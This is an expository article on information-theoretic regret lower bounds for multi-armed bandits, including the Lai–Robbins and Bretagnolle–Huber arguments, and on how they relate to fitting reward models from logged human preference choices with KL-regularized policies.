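# Information-Theoretic Regret Lower Bounds in Bandits and the Identification of Reward Models from Logged Choices

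## What are bandits, reward models and logged choices?

A multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. In each round, a learner picks one of a fixed set of options, called arms, and receives a random reward whose distribution depends on the arm. The learner sees only the chosen arm's reward. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine, because the learner is like a gambler deciding which of several machines to play next. Lattimore and Szepesvári, in *Bandit Algorithms*, trace the problem to a 1933 article by William Thompson, who was thinking of medical trials and how cruel it is to run one without adjusting treatments as results come in. Websites now use bandit algorithms to choose news stories, prices and advertisements.

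Learning from logged choices is a different problem that uses some of the same mathematics. Developers of language models collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask people which response they prefer, and fit a scoring function, called the reward model, to those preferences. They then train a policy, a rule that gives each possible response a probability, to produce responses that score well. In the simplest version, the log is complete before learning starts, so the learner doesn't choose which responses people compare. The log records which of two responses somebody preferred, but it contains no rewards.

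### Arms, gaps and regret

Lattimore and Szepesvári give an example of the dilemma in a bandit problem. A player has pulled each of two levers five times. The left lever has paid 4 dollars on average and the right lever 2, and ten pulls remain. If these averages are accurate, the left lever is the best choice for the next pull. But the difference comes from a single extra payout of 10 dollars, and a player who never pulls the right lever again won't find out whether its lower average was just bad luck.

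The standard stochastic version has $K$ arms and $T$ rounds. Arm $a$ has a fixed reward distribution with mean $\mu_a$, which the learner does not know. Write $\mu^\star$ for the largest mean, $\Delta_a = \mu^\star - \mu_a$ for the gap of arm $a$, and $N_a(T)$ for the number of times the learner pulls arm $a$ in $T$ rounds. If $X_t$ is the reward in round $t$, the regret is

$$R(T) \;=\; T\mu^\star - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} X_t\Big] \;=\; \sum_{a=1}^{K} \Delta_a\, \mathbb{E}[N_a(T)].$$

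The first expression defines regret as what the best arm would have earned on average minus what the learner earned on average. The second expression adds up the same loss arm by arm, which works because the learner pulls exactly one arm each round. A round spent on arm $a$ loses $\Delta_a$ on average, whatever happened earlier, and the learner spends $\mathbb{E}[N_a(T)]$ such rounds on average. Nearly every proof about stochastic bandits starts from this identity, because it reduces the analysis of regret to counting how often a learner must pull each bad arm.

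Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, call this quantity the pseudo-regret. Its benchmark is the arm with the highest mean reward. A stricter benchmark would be the arm with the highest total reward in the rounds actually played, but chance alone then adds a term of order $\sqrt{T}$, which would hide the logarithmic effects studied here.

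Suppose a writing assistant repeatedly receives the same prompt and has three possible responses, A, B and C. Their mean rewards are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and each observed reward is the mean plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. The gaps from the best mean are 0, 0.2 and 0.5. If a learner gives A 900 times, B 60 times and C 40 times on average over 1,000 rounds, its regret is 60 × 0.2 + 40 × 0.5 = 32. An assistant that never learns and always draws A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 has regret 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.13 per round. Its regret grows linearly and reaches 130 after 1,000 rounds.

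### KL divergence, or how fast data tell two worlds apart

With noise this large, a single reward says almost nothing about whether it came from A or B. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence puts a number on "almost nothing". For distributions with densities $p$ and $q$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[\log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right].$$

This is the average log-likelihood ratio in favour of $P$ when $P$ is the truth. Take $P$ to be a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and $Q$ the same with mean $d$. The log ratio at a point $x$ is

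$$\frac{(x-d)^2 - x^2}{2} = \frac{d^2}{2} - dx.$$

Under $P$ the average of $x$ is zero, so the second term drops out and the divergence is $d^2/2$.

Divergences of independent observations add, so $m$ observations have a total divergence of $m d^2/2$. A and B differ by 0.2, which gives 0.02 per observation, so one unit of evidence takes 50 observations. A and C differ by 0.5, which gives 0.125 per observation, so it takes only 8. Halving a gap quadruples the number of observations needed to detect it. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is not symmetric in general, but it is for Gaussians of equal variance.

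### From people's choices to a reward model

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example of preference data. The prompt asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline. The other advises saying "you were busy" and leaving the professor to deal with it. The labeller prefers the first, and the log records the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one.

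Turning such records into scores takes an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. In its original form, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, each item has a positive strength, and item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability equal to $i$'s share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward $r$ gives

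$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)}+e^{r(y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Zeng and colleagues also derive the formula from a model of noisy judgement, in which a person perceives each response's reward plus a random error and picks the response with the higher perceived reward. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the result is exactly the logistic formula. In the example, people would prefer A to B about 55% of the time, B to C 57% and A to C 62%. The formula depends only on differences in reward, so choices cannot determine the zero point of the reward scale.

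We fit the reward model by maximum likelihood. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write the loss for one record as $-\log \sigma(r(y_w)-r(y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser. They minimize the average of this loss over the log. The loss is small when the model scores winners well above losers.

The comparisons in the log depend on the logging policy, which is the policy that produced the responses. Suppose it draws A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and draws the two responses of a pair independently. Out of $n$ = 1,000 pairs, about 400 compare A with B, 100 compare A with C and 80 compare B with C. The other 420 show the same response twice and carry no information about rewards. Exact repeats are rare with long texts, but people still seldom judge the kinds of responses that the logging policy seldom produces. A bandit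 learner that is uncertain about C could try it a few more times.

### The KL-regularized objective and its best policy

Developers do not usually let the new policy chase the fitted reward without restraint. They penalize it for departing from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the model as it stood before this stage of training. For a fixed prompt the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

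A larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. Rafailov and colleagues, who write $\beta$ for $1/\eta$, say the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. Any response that the reference policy never gives carries an infinite penalty, so the trained policy can only reweight the responses that the reference policy already produces.

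This objective has an exact solution. The derivation in *Learning When to Think* (2026), a paper on training vision-language models, uses a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint that probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

$$r(y) - \frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Solve for the logarithm and exponentiate. Everything that does not depend on $y$ goes into a normalizing constant, which leaves

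$$\pi^\star(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\eta r(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\eta r(y)}.$$

Because $J$ is strictly concave in $\pi$, this stationary point is the unique maximum. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of $\eta$ times the reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. Adding a constant to every reward changes $Z$ but not the policy, so the rewards' zero point can stay undetermined here.

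The formula also works backwards. Solving it for $r(y)$ and substituting into $J$ gives a compact expression for what any other policy loses:

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^\star).$$

Rafailov and colleagues used the same inversion to train a policy directly on choices, without a separate reward model. This works because $Z$ cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from another.

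In the table, the logging policy of the example doubles as the reference policy.

| Response | Mean reward | Gap | Logging and reference policy | Best policy, η = 1 | Best policy, η = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.563 | 0.901 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.369 | 0.098 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.068 | 0.001 |

At $\eta = 10$, the best policy has an objective value of 0.741. Always answering A gives a higher raw reward, but the penalty lowers its objective value to 0.731. Keeping the reference policy gives 0.670.

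The logging policy and the reference policy can differ. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) assumes they are the same "for simplicity". In practice, people reuse public preference data from models they do not have. Rafailov and colleagues then build a substitute reference policy from the preferred responses in the log. This reduces the mismatch between the two policies but does not remove it.

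*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) uses the same objective whether the feedback is numerical rewards or Bradley–Terry choices. The best policy is therefore the same in both settings, and only the method of estimating $r$ differs.

### Paying every round, or answering once

Regret adds up losses over all $T$ rounds, including those the learner spent exploring. Suboptimality is the loss of a single final policy, which is $J(\pi^\star) - J(\pi)$ under the KL-regularized objective. In lecture slides on reinforcement learning, Jamieson notes that a criterion like this ignores losses during exploration, and that "playing bad policies is fine" along the way. Suboptimality is the natural measure for logged data, where bad responses in the log don't count against the learner.

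A learner with low regret also provides a decent final policy. If we pick one of the $T$ rounds at random and use the learner's rule from that round, the expected loss is $R(T)/T$. But minimizing regret can conflict with identifying the best arm with near certainty. Lattimore and Szepesvári point out that a learner with the lowest possible long-run regret pulls bad arms so rarely that, on some problems, its probability of naming the wrong arm at the end shrinks only polynomially in $T$. Dividing the rounds evenly among the arms makes that probability shrink exponentially, but gives very high regret.

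Online learning can also include the KL penalty, which changes the meaning of "regret". Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, sum $J(\pi^\star) - J(\pi_t)$ over rounds, where $\pi_t$ is the policy in round $t$. They warn that an algorithm can do very well on this measure without doing well on ordinary regret. In the table's example, a learner that plays the best policy for $\eta = 1$ from the first round has zero KL-regularized regret but loses about 0.108 of plain reward in every round.

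### What a lower bound claims

An upper bound guarantees how well one algorithm performs, while a lower bound limits how well any possible algorithm can perform. A simple lower bound from Lattimore and Szepesvári can be applied to the example. If a response's mean reward is either 0.6 or 0.8, any rule for deciding which from 25 of its rewards errs with probability at least 15% in at least one of the two cases. The bound can't be guaranteed for each case separately, because a rule that always answers 0.8 is never wrong when the mean is 0.8.

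Bandit theory deals with such lucky guessers in two ways, which give different kinds of bound. For a worst-case, or minimax, bound, we fix the algorithm and then choose the problem on which it does worst. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that for every algorithm, whenever $T \ge K-1$, there is a problem with unit-variance Gaussian rewards and means between 0 and 1 on which the regret is at least $\sqrt{(K-1)T}/27$. The problem may change with $T$. For three arms, their proof uses gaps of about 0.007 for 10,000 rounds and gaps ten times smaller for a million. Ji, Di and colleagues apply the same approach to logged data. They consider algorithms that map $n$ samples to a policy, and study the smallest suboptimality that any such algorithm can guarantee across all problems whose logs cover the best policy well enough.

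A per-problem bound describes how regret grows with $T$ on a fixed problem, such as the example with gaps 0.2 and 0.5. Such a bound can't cover every algorithm, because an assistant that always answers A has no regret on this problem, though it would have large regret if C were the best response. The bound is therefore restricted to uniformly good algorithms, whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of $T$ on every problem in the class. The Lai–Robbins bound shows that their regret grows at least logarithmically in $T$, with a constant that depends on the problem. This is consistent with the worst-case $\sqrt{T}$ bound because the constant grows without limit as the gaps shrink.

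## Why must a good bandit learner pay logarithmic regret?

If a learner gives up on the best arm too early, it loses the gap in every remaining round, for a total loss proportional to $T$. To keep the expected loss small, it must reduce the probability of this mistake to about $1/T$. Error probabilities fall at best exponentially in the KL divergence the learner has accumulated, so reaching $1/T$ takes about $\log T$ units of evidence. If the learner can only get that evidence by pulling an arm that looks worse, its expected regret grows with each unit it collects.

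### One unknown arm, two possible worlds

Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013), in *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits*, turn this idea into a short proof. Arm 1 always pays 0. Arm 2 pays a Gaussian reward with variance 1, whose mean is $-\Delta$ in one world (the minus world) and $+\Delta$ in the other (the plus world). The learner may know all of this, including the value of $\Delta$. It just doesn't know which world it is in. Arm 1 is best in the minus world and arm 2 in the plus world, and a wrong pull costs $\Delta$ in either. Write $R_-(T)$ and $R_+(T)$ for the regret in the two worlds. Then for every algorithm and every $T$,

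$$\max\{R_-(T),\,R_+(T)\} \;\ge\; \frac{\log(T\Delta^2/2)}{4\Delta}.$$

The proof begins by adding the two regrets. If $A_t$ is the arm the learner pulls in round $t$,

$$R_-(T)+R_+(T) \;=\; \Delta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mathbb{P}_-(A_t=2)+\mathbb{P}_+(A_t=1)\Big).$$

Each pull is in effect a guess about which world the learner is in. The guess is wrong if the learner pulls arm 2 in the minus world or arm 1 in the plus world. The bracket is the sum of these two error probabilities, so a lower bound on that sum gives a lower bound on regret.

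Such a floor exists for any pair of distributions. If $p$ and $q$ are their densities, then any rule that guesses which of them produced the data satisfies

$$\mathbb{P}_p(\text{guess } q)+\mathbb{P}_q(\text{guess } p)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\exp\big(-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\big).$$

This is a form of the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which Jean Bretagnolle and Catherine Huber proved in the late 1970s. It also gives the earlier figure of 15% for the error in telling a mean of 0.6 from a mean of 0.8 with 25 rewards. The total divergence there is 0.5, so the two error probabilities must sum to at least half of $e^{-0.5}$, or 0.30, and at least one of them must be 0.15 or more.

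The inequality takes three steps to prove. The best possible rule guesses whichever distribution has the higher density at the observed data, and its two errors add up to $\int \min(p,q)$. Next, $pq$ is the product of $\min(p,q)$ and $\max(p,q)$, and the integrals of these two functions sum to 2, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\Big(\int\sqrt{pq}\Big)^2\;\le\;\int\min(p,q)\int\max(p,q)\;\le\;2\int\min(p,q).$$

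Finally, Jensen's inequality moves a logarithm inside an average:

$$\Big(\int\sqrt{pq}\Big)^2=\exp\Big(2\log\mathbb{E}_p\sqrt{q/p}\Big)\;\ge\;\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_p\log\frac{q}{p}\Big)=\exp\big(-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\big).$$

The better-known Pinsker inequality is too weak here. It bounds the difference between the two worlds' probabilities of any event by $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, which is no restriction once the divergence reaches 2. A proof of logarithmic regret has to handle divergences up to order $\log T$, where the learner's errors are rare but still add substantially to its regret.

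### Only pulls of arm 2 count as evidence

In the bandit problem, $p$ and $q$ are the distributions of the learner's whole history up to round $t$ in the minus world and the plus world. The likelihood of a history is a product over rounds. Each round contributes the probability that the learner picks its arm, given the past, and the density of the reward that follows. The learner applies the same rule in both worlds, so the first kind of factor cancels from the likelihood ratio. Pulls of arm 1 pay 0 in both worlds and cancel as well. A pull of arm 2 compares two Gaussians whose means are $2\Delta$ apart, which adds $(2\Delta)^2/2=2\Delta^2$ on average. The divergence after $t$ rounds is therefore

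$$2\Delta^2\,\mathbb{E}_-[N_2(t)].$$

The proof relates information to regret by taking the expectation in the minus world, where every pull of arm 2 adds regret.

Let $x=\mathbb{E}_-[N_2(T)]$ be the average number of times the learner pulls arm 2 in the minus world. Pull counts never fall, so the divergence is at most $2\Delta^2x$ in every round. The larger of the two regrets is at least half their sum, and it is also at least the regret in the minus world:

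$$\max\{R_-,R_+\}\ge\frac{\Delta T}{4}\,e^{-2\Delta^2x},\qquad \max\{R_-,R_+\}\ge\Delta x.$$

A learner that seldom tries arm 2 makes the first floor high, and one that tries it often makes the second high. Averaging the two gives

$$\max\{R_-,R_+\}\;\ge\;\frac{\Delta}{2}\Big(x+\frac{T}{4}\,e^{-2\Delta^2x}\Big).$$

The learner can choose $x$, so the proof takes the value that minimizes the right-hand side. Setting the derivative to zero gives $x=\log(T\Delta^2/2)/(2\Delta^2)$, and the right-hand side becomes $(\log(T\Delta^2/2)+1)/(4\Delta)$. Dropping the 1 gives the theorem.

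With $\Delta=0.1$ and a million rounds, $T\Delta^2/2=5{,}000$. Its logarithm is 8.5, and dividing by 0.4 gives about 21. Doubling the horizon adds less than 2. The table shows the two floors for several values of $x$.

| Average pulls of arm 2 in the minus world | Regret in the minus world | Floor on the mean of the two regrets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 3,383 |
| 200 | 20 | 458 |
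| 300 | 30 | 62 |
| 400 | 40 | 8 |

In each row, the larger of the two regrets is at least as big as both entries. The first hundred pulls add 10 to one floor and take more than 21,000 off the other, in the last column. By 400 pulls, another hundred would raise the first floor by more than it could lower the second. The two floors cross near 331 pulls, at a regret of about 33. The theorem's bound of 21 is lower because it averages the two floors instead of taking the larger.

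### A bound for each problem

The two-point theorem holds for every algorithm because it bounds regret in the worse of two worlds, but it doesn't identify which world that is. A rule that always plays arm 2 has no regret in the plus world and a regret of 100,000 in the minus world. The per-problem bound excludes such rules because it covers only uniformly good algorithms.

The shortest proof uses what Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2018), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, call the fundamental inequality. Let $\nu$ and $\nu'$ be two bandit problems, with reward distributions $\nu_a$ and $\nu'_a$ for arm $a$. Let $Z$ be any number between 0 and 1 that the learner's history determines, for example the share of rounds it spent on some arm. Then

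$$\sum_{a=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}_\nu[N_a(T)]\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu_a\,\|\,\nu'_a)\;\ge\;\mathrm{kl}\big(\mathbb{E}_\nu[Z],\,\mathbb{E}_{\nu'}[Z]\big),$$

where $\mathrm{kl}(p,q)$ is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities $p$ and $q$. The left-hand side is the divergence between the two histories, by the same cancellation as before, now with all $K$ arms. For the right-hand side, imagine that after the last round somebody tosses a coin that lands heads with probability $Z$. Its overall chance of heads is $\mathbb{E}_\nu[Z]$ in one problem and $\mathbb{E}_{\nu'}[Z]$ in the other. The toss depends on the problem only through the history, so it can't separate the two problems better than the history does.

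Now fix a problem $\nu$ and a suboptimal arm $a$. The confusing alternative $\nu'$ leaves every other arm alone and replaces arm $a$'s distribution with one whose mean exceeds $\mu^\star$. Take $Z=N_a(T)/T$, the share of rounds on arm $a$, and write $p$ and $q$ for its expectations under $\nu$ and $\nu'$. All terms on the left vanish except the one for arm $a$. On the right, the elementary inequality

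$$\mathrm{kl}(p,q)\;\ge\;(1-p)\log\frac{1}{1-q}-\log 2$$

separates the two worlds. In the true problem arm $a$ is suboptimal, so a uniformly good algorithm pulls it a vanishing share of the time and $p$ tends to 0. In the alternative all the other arms are suboptimal. The algorithm pulls them fewer than $T^\alpha$ times in total, for any $\alpha>0$ once $T$ is large enough, so $1-q\le T^{\alpha-1}$ and the logarithm is at least $(1-\alpha)\log T$. Since $\alpha$ can be as small as we like,

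$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{\mathbb{E}_\nu[N_a(T)]}{\log T}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\mathrm{KL}(\nu_a\,\|\,\nu'_a)}.$$

This holds for every alternative, so the strongest version uses the one that is hardest to distinguish from the truth. Write $\mathcal{K}_{\inf}(\nu_a,\mu^\star)$ for the smallest divergence (strictly, the infimum) from $\nu_a$ to any distribution in the class with a mean above $\mu^\star$. Multiplying each arm's pulls by its gap and adding up gives

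$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{R(T)}{\log T}\;\ge\;\sum_{a:\,\Delta_a>0}\frac{\Delta_a}{\mathcal{K}_{\inf}(\nu_a,\mu^\star)}.$$

Lai and Robbins proved this in 1985 for one-parameter families, such as coin flips or Gaussians of known variance, in which the mean fixes the whole distribution. For these families, $\mathcal{K}_{\inf}$ is the divergence from the arm's distribution to the member of the family with mean $\mu^\star$. Burnetas and Katehakis introduced $\mathcal{K}_{\inf}$ in 1996 to cover families with several parameters. The proof above works for any class. Researchers have since found algorithms that attain the constant for many classes, so the bound can't be improved asymptotically for those classes.

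For Gaussian rewards with variance 1, $\mathcal{K}_{\inf}$ is $\Delta_a^2/2$. A learner must therefore pull arm $a$ about $(2/\Delta_a^2)\log T$ times, which adds about $(2/\Delta_a)\log T$ to its regret. In the writing-assistant example, with gaps of 0.2 and 0.5, this means $50\log T$ pulls of B and $8\log T$ pulls of C. Over a million rounds, the leading terms are 691 pulls of B, 111 pulls of C, and a total regret of 193. B accounts for 138 of that regret, even though each pull of B adds only 0.2, compared with 0.5 for C.

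Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, point out that logarithmic regret is impossible if the class of reward distributions has no restrictions, because $\mathcal{K}_{\inf}$ can then be zero. For example, adding a one-in-a-billion chance of an enormous jackpot to a poor arm can raise its mean above any threshold, yet almost no finite set of pulls would show the difference. Assumptions such as bounded rewards or a known bound on the variance rule this out.

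The theorem also assumes that the learner starts with no data of its own. *Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* (2026) builds on the theorem to derive a lower bound for learners that also have the records of another, unknown policy.

### Where the factor of eight comes from

In the minus world with $\Delta=0.1$, the per-problem bound has a leading term of $(2/\Delta)\log T$, which is about 276 after a million rounds. The two-point theorem gives 21 for the same arms. The per-problem figure is larger because its constant, $2/\Delta$, is eight times the theorem's $1/(4\Delta)$, and because its logarithm, $\log T$, is 13.8, while the theorem's, $\log(T\Delta^2/2)$, is 8.5.

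The averaging step loses a factor of two. Using the larger of the two floors instead gives $W(T\Delta^2/2)/(2\Delta)$, where $W(u)$ is the number $v$ that solves $ve^v=u$. For large $u$, $W(u)$ is slightly less than $\log u$, so the leading constant doubles to $1/(2\Delta)$. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz get almost the same bound from the fundamental inequality, with $T\Delta^2/1.2$ inside $W$. Their bound is about 35 in the example.

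The remaining factor of four comes from the choice of alternative. The two-point proof compares a mean of $-\Delta$ with a mean of $+\Delta$, so each pull of arm 2 provides $2\Delta^2$ of evidence. The per-problem proof compares $-\Delta$ with a mean barely above 0. That halves the distance between the means and cuts the evidence per pull to $\Delta^2/2$, so the learner needs four times as many pulls.

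This second factor reflects what the learner knows. In the two-point problem the gap is $\Delta$ in both worlds, so a learner that knows the gap never has to consider a mean just above 0. In *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016) studied two Gaussian arms and found a strategy for a known gap whose regret has the leading term $\log(T\Delta^2)/(2\Delta)$. This matches the sharper two-point bound, so the factor of two came from looseness in the original proof. The factor of four is the reduction in leading-term regret from knowing the gap. Knowing the best mean as well would keep regret bounded. They also show that a learner can't reach the best constants by doing all its testing before committing to one arm, whether or not it knows the gap.

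Why not put the alternative just above 0 in a proof for a fixed number of rounds? The trouble is that mistakes become cheap in that world. A finite-time inequality from Lattimore and Szepesvári's book, which *Regret Analysis of Sleeping Competing Bandits* (2026) restates, shows the trade-off. If an alternative raises arm $a$'s mean by $\lambda>\Delta_a$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_\nu[N_a(T)]\;\ge\;\frac{\log T+\log\big(\min\{\lambda-\Delta_a,\Delta_a\}/4\big)-\log\big(R_\nu(T)+R_{\nu'}(T)\big)}{\mathrm{KL}(\nu_a\,\|\,\nu'_a)}.$$

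A closer alternative shrinks the denominator, which strengthens the bound, but it also shrinks $\lambda-\Delta_a$ in the numerator, which weakens it. Suppose $\Delta=0.1$ and a learner's regrets in the two worlds sum to at most 200 over a million rounds. With an alternative mean of $+0.1$, the learner must pull arm 2 at least 241 times in the minus world. This lower bound rises to 447 with an alternative mean of $+0.02$, but is only 44 with $+0.001$. The best alternative at this horizon is near $+0.02$ and gives a regret lower bound of about 45. As $T$ grows, $\log T$ outweighs the other terms and the best alternative moves towards 0, but the full factor of four appears only in the limit.

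### What happens before the logarithm

Every learner plays finitely many rounds, so how much does an asymptotic bound tell us about one that stops after ten thousand?

Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz simulated six arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.05, 0.04, 0.02, 0.015, 0.01 and 0.005, and 0 otherwise. The learner used Thompson sampling, which draws a mean for each arm from its posterior distribution and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Averaged over 500 runs, regret grew almost linearly at first. Even on longer horizons it stayed well below the Lai–Robbins line.

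This is consistent with the theorem, which fixes the long-run slope of regret against $\log T$. A regret curve can eventually have that slope while staying far below the line. For these six arms, the line is about $16.3\log T$, which is 112 at 1,000 rounds, but a player who pulled the worst arm every time would lose only 45 by then. The line stays above the largest possible regret until about 2,900 rounds.

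Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz describe three phases. At first the learner has too little evidence to tell the arms apart and pulls them about equally often, so regret grows linearly. The differences between the arms become visible in a transition phase. Regret grows logarithmically only in the last phase, when the learner is already confident and keeps checking that it is right. They note that when there are many arms, learners may not reach this phase in applications.

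They also prove a bound for the first, linear phase. If an algorithm pulls the best arm at least as often as uniform random choice would on every problem in the class, then it pulls each suboptimal arm at least $T/(2K)$ times on average, as long as $T\le 1/(8\,\mathcal{K}_{\inf})$. The argument again compares the original problem with one in which arm $a$ is best. Arm $a$ would get at least $1/K$ of the pulls in that second problem, and so few rounds give the learner too little evidence to behave very differently in the original. The bound covers about 625 rounds for two coins with success probabilities 0.5 and 0.49, but only 25 for the Gaussian pair with a gap of 0.1. In their simulations, the linear phase appeared to last longer than the theorem guarantees.

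For large $T$, they show that the number of pulls is at least $\log T/\mathcal{K}_{\inf}$ minus a correction of order $\log\log T$. Honda and Takemura had found an algorithm with a correction of this order for bounded rewards, so a learner can stay below $\log T/\mathcal{K}_{\inf}$ by an amount that grows with $T$. However, the explicit finite-time bound is hard to use. One of its error terms includes the ninth power of $\log T$ inside a logarithm, and even with the most convenient constants, the bound is trivial until $T$ is above $10^{13}$. A different margin in the proof might lower this threshold, since they chose theirs partly for convenience.

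Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, measured how much each step of the lower-bound proof loses on real data. The arms were the ten most-rated films in the MovieLens 100K dataset, and a pull gave a reward of 1 if a randomly drawn viewer had rated the film at least four stars. After 20,000 rounds, algorithms that attain the Lai–Robbins constant in the limit had between 53% and 81% of the regret predicted by the asymptotic formula, which is that constant times the logarithm of the number of rounds. UCB1, an older algorithm that does not attain the constant, had about four times the predicted regret. At this horizon, the constant therefore separates efficient algorithms from wasteful ones but overstates the regret of the efficient ones.

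The steps in the breakdown err in opposite directions. Reducing the whole history to the share of rounds on one arm discards evidence, which accounts for 54% to 98% of the limit on the positive side. Requiring subpolynomial regret on every problem and letting $T$ go to infinity account for 77% to 87% on the negative side, because these algorithms had not needed as much evidence by round 20,000 as the limit requires. The fundamental inequality avoids the limit, but when Balsubramani applied it to the algorithms' actual behaviour, it certified only 16% to 37% of the pulls they made. At practical horizons, the asymptotic formula is too high to be a lower bound, and the rigorous bounds are well below the number of pulls good algorithms make.

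Balsubramani also tightens the testing step by keeping $(\int\sqrt{pq})^2$ instead of bounding it with Jensen's inequality. For two Gaussians a distance $g$ apart, each observation multiplies this quantity by $e^{-g^2/4}$, compared with $e^{-g^2/2}$ in the Bretagnolle–Huber bound. The sharper bound therefore requires nearly twice as many pulls if their number is fixed in advance. Most of this gain disappears when the learner adapts. An efficient algorithm stops testing an arm once the evidence against it reaches about $\log t$, so the log-likelihood ratio varies little from run to run and Jensen's inequality loosens the bound only slightly. In exact calculations for film arms over 3,000 rounds, the exponent improved by a factor of between 1.03 and 1.40.

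### The worst gap for a given horizon

The two-point theorem also implies the worst-case square-root bound for two arms. Over a million rounds, it gives a regret of at least 3.3 for a gap of 1 and 21 for a gap of 0.1. The bound is largest when the gap $\Delta$ is about $3.84/\sqrt{T}$, where it equals $0.13\sqrt{T}$, or 130 for a million rounds. For gaps below $1.41/\sqrt{T}$ the bound is negative and therefore uninformative, but with gaps this small even choosing the worse arm every round adds little regret.

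According to Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2016) in *Batched Bandit Problems*, the best achievable regret with two arms is, up to constant factors, the smaller of $\Delta T$ and $\log(T\Delta^2)/\Delta$, with the logarithm replaced by 1 whenever it is smaller than 1. They add that Lai and Robbins's asymptotic framework gives sharp constants but loses the correct dependence on $\Delta$ inside the logarithm. For a fixed gap $\Delta$, the ratio of $\log(T\Delta^2)$ to $\log T$ approaches 1 as $T$ grows. When the gap is near $1/\sqrt{T}$, the difference between them determines whether regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$ or $\sqrt{T}\log T$.

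For $K$ arms with rewards between 0 and 1, every algorithm has a problem on which its regret is at least $\min\{\sqrt{KT},T\}/20$. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz prove this by starting from $K$ fair coins. The pull counts add up to $T$, so some arm gets at most $T/K$ pulls on average. They then raise that arm's success probability to $1/2+\varepsilon$. Each pull of the arm provides about $2\varepsilon^2$ of evidence, so by Pinsker's inequality the arm's share of the rounds can rise by at most about $\varepsilon\sqrt{T/K}$. With $\varepsilon=\tfrac14\sqrt{K/T}$, the rise is about a quarter. The learner therefore still spends much of its time on the wrong arms and loses $\varepsilon$ on each of those pulls, which adds up to a multiple of $\sqrt{KT}$. With ten arms and a million rounds, the bound is 158.

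In this construction, the gap shrinks as the horizon grows, so the learner collects only about $1/8$ of a unit of evidence however long it plays and never finds out which arm is best. On a fixed problem, it collects about $\log T$ units and ends up nearly certain, but collecting that much evidence requires logarithmic regret. For two Gaussian arms, Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore designed strategies that do well in both situations. They are asymptotically optimal on each fixed problem and also have worst-case regret of the best possible order.

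### Rare but very large losses

All these bounds concern average regret. An algorithm that attains the Lai–Robbins constant explores just enough to minimize that average, so bad luck can leave it with large regret. Fan and Glynn showed in 2024 that for Gaussian rewards of known variance, and for some other one-parameter families, the probability that such an algorithm's regret exceeds $x$ falls only about as fast as $1/x$, over a range that extends almost to $T$.

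A rough calculation shows where the $1/x$ comes from. Suppose the best arm's early rewards happen to look like draws from some poor distribution $\tilde\nu$, with a mean below that of the second-best arm, $\mu_2$. An optimal learner then pulls the best arm only about $\log x/\mathcal{K}_{\inf}(\tilde\nu,\mu_2)$ times in the next $x$ rounds. The probability that this many rewards from the true distribution $\nu_1$ all keep up the false impression is about

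$$\exp\left(-\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\tilde\nu\,\|\,\nu_1)}{\mathcal{K}_{\inf}(\tilde\nu,\mu_2)}\,\log x\right)=x^{-\mathrm{KL}(\tilde\nu\|\nu_1)/\mathcal{K}_{\inf}(\tilde\nu,\mu_2)}.$$

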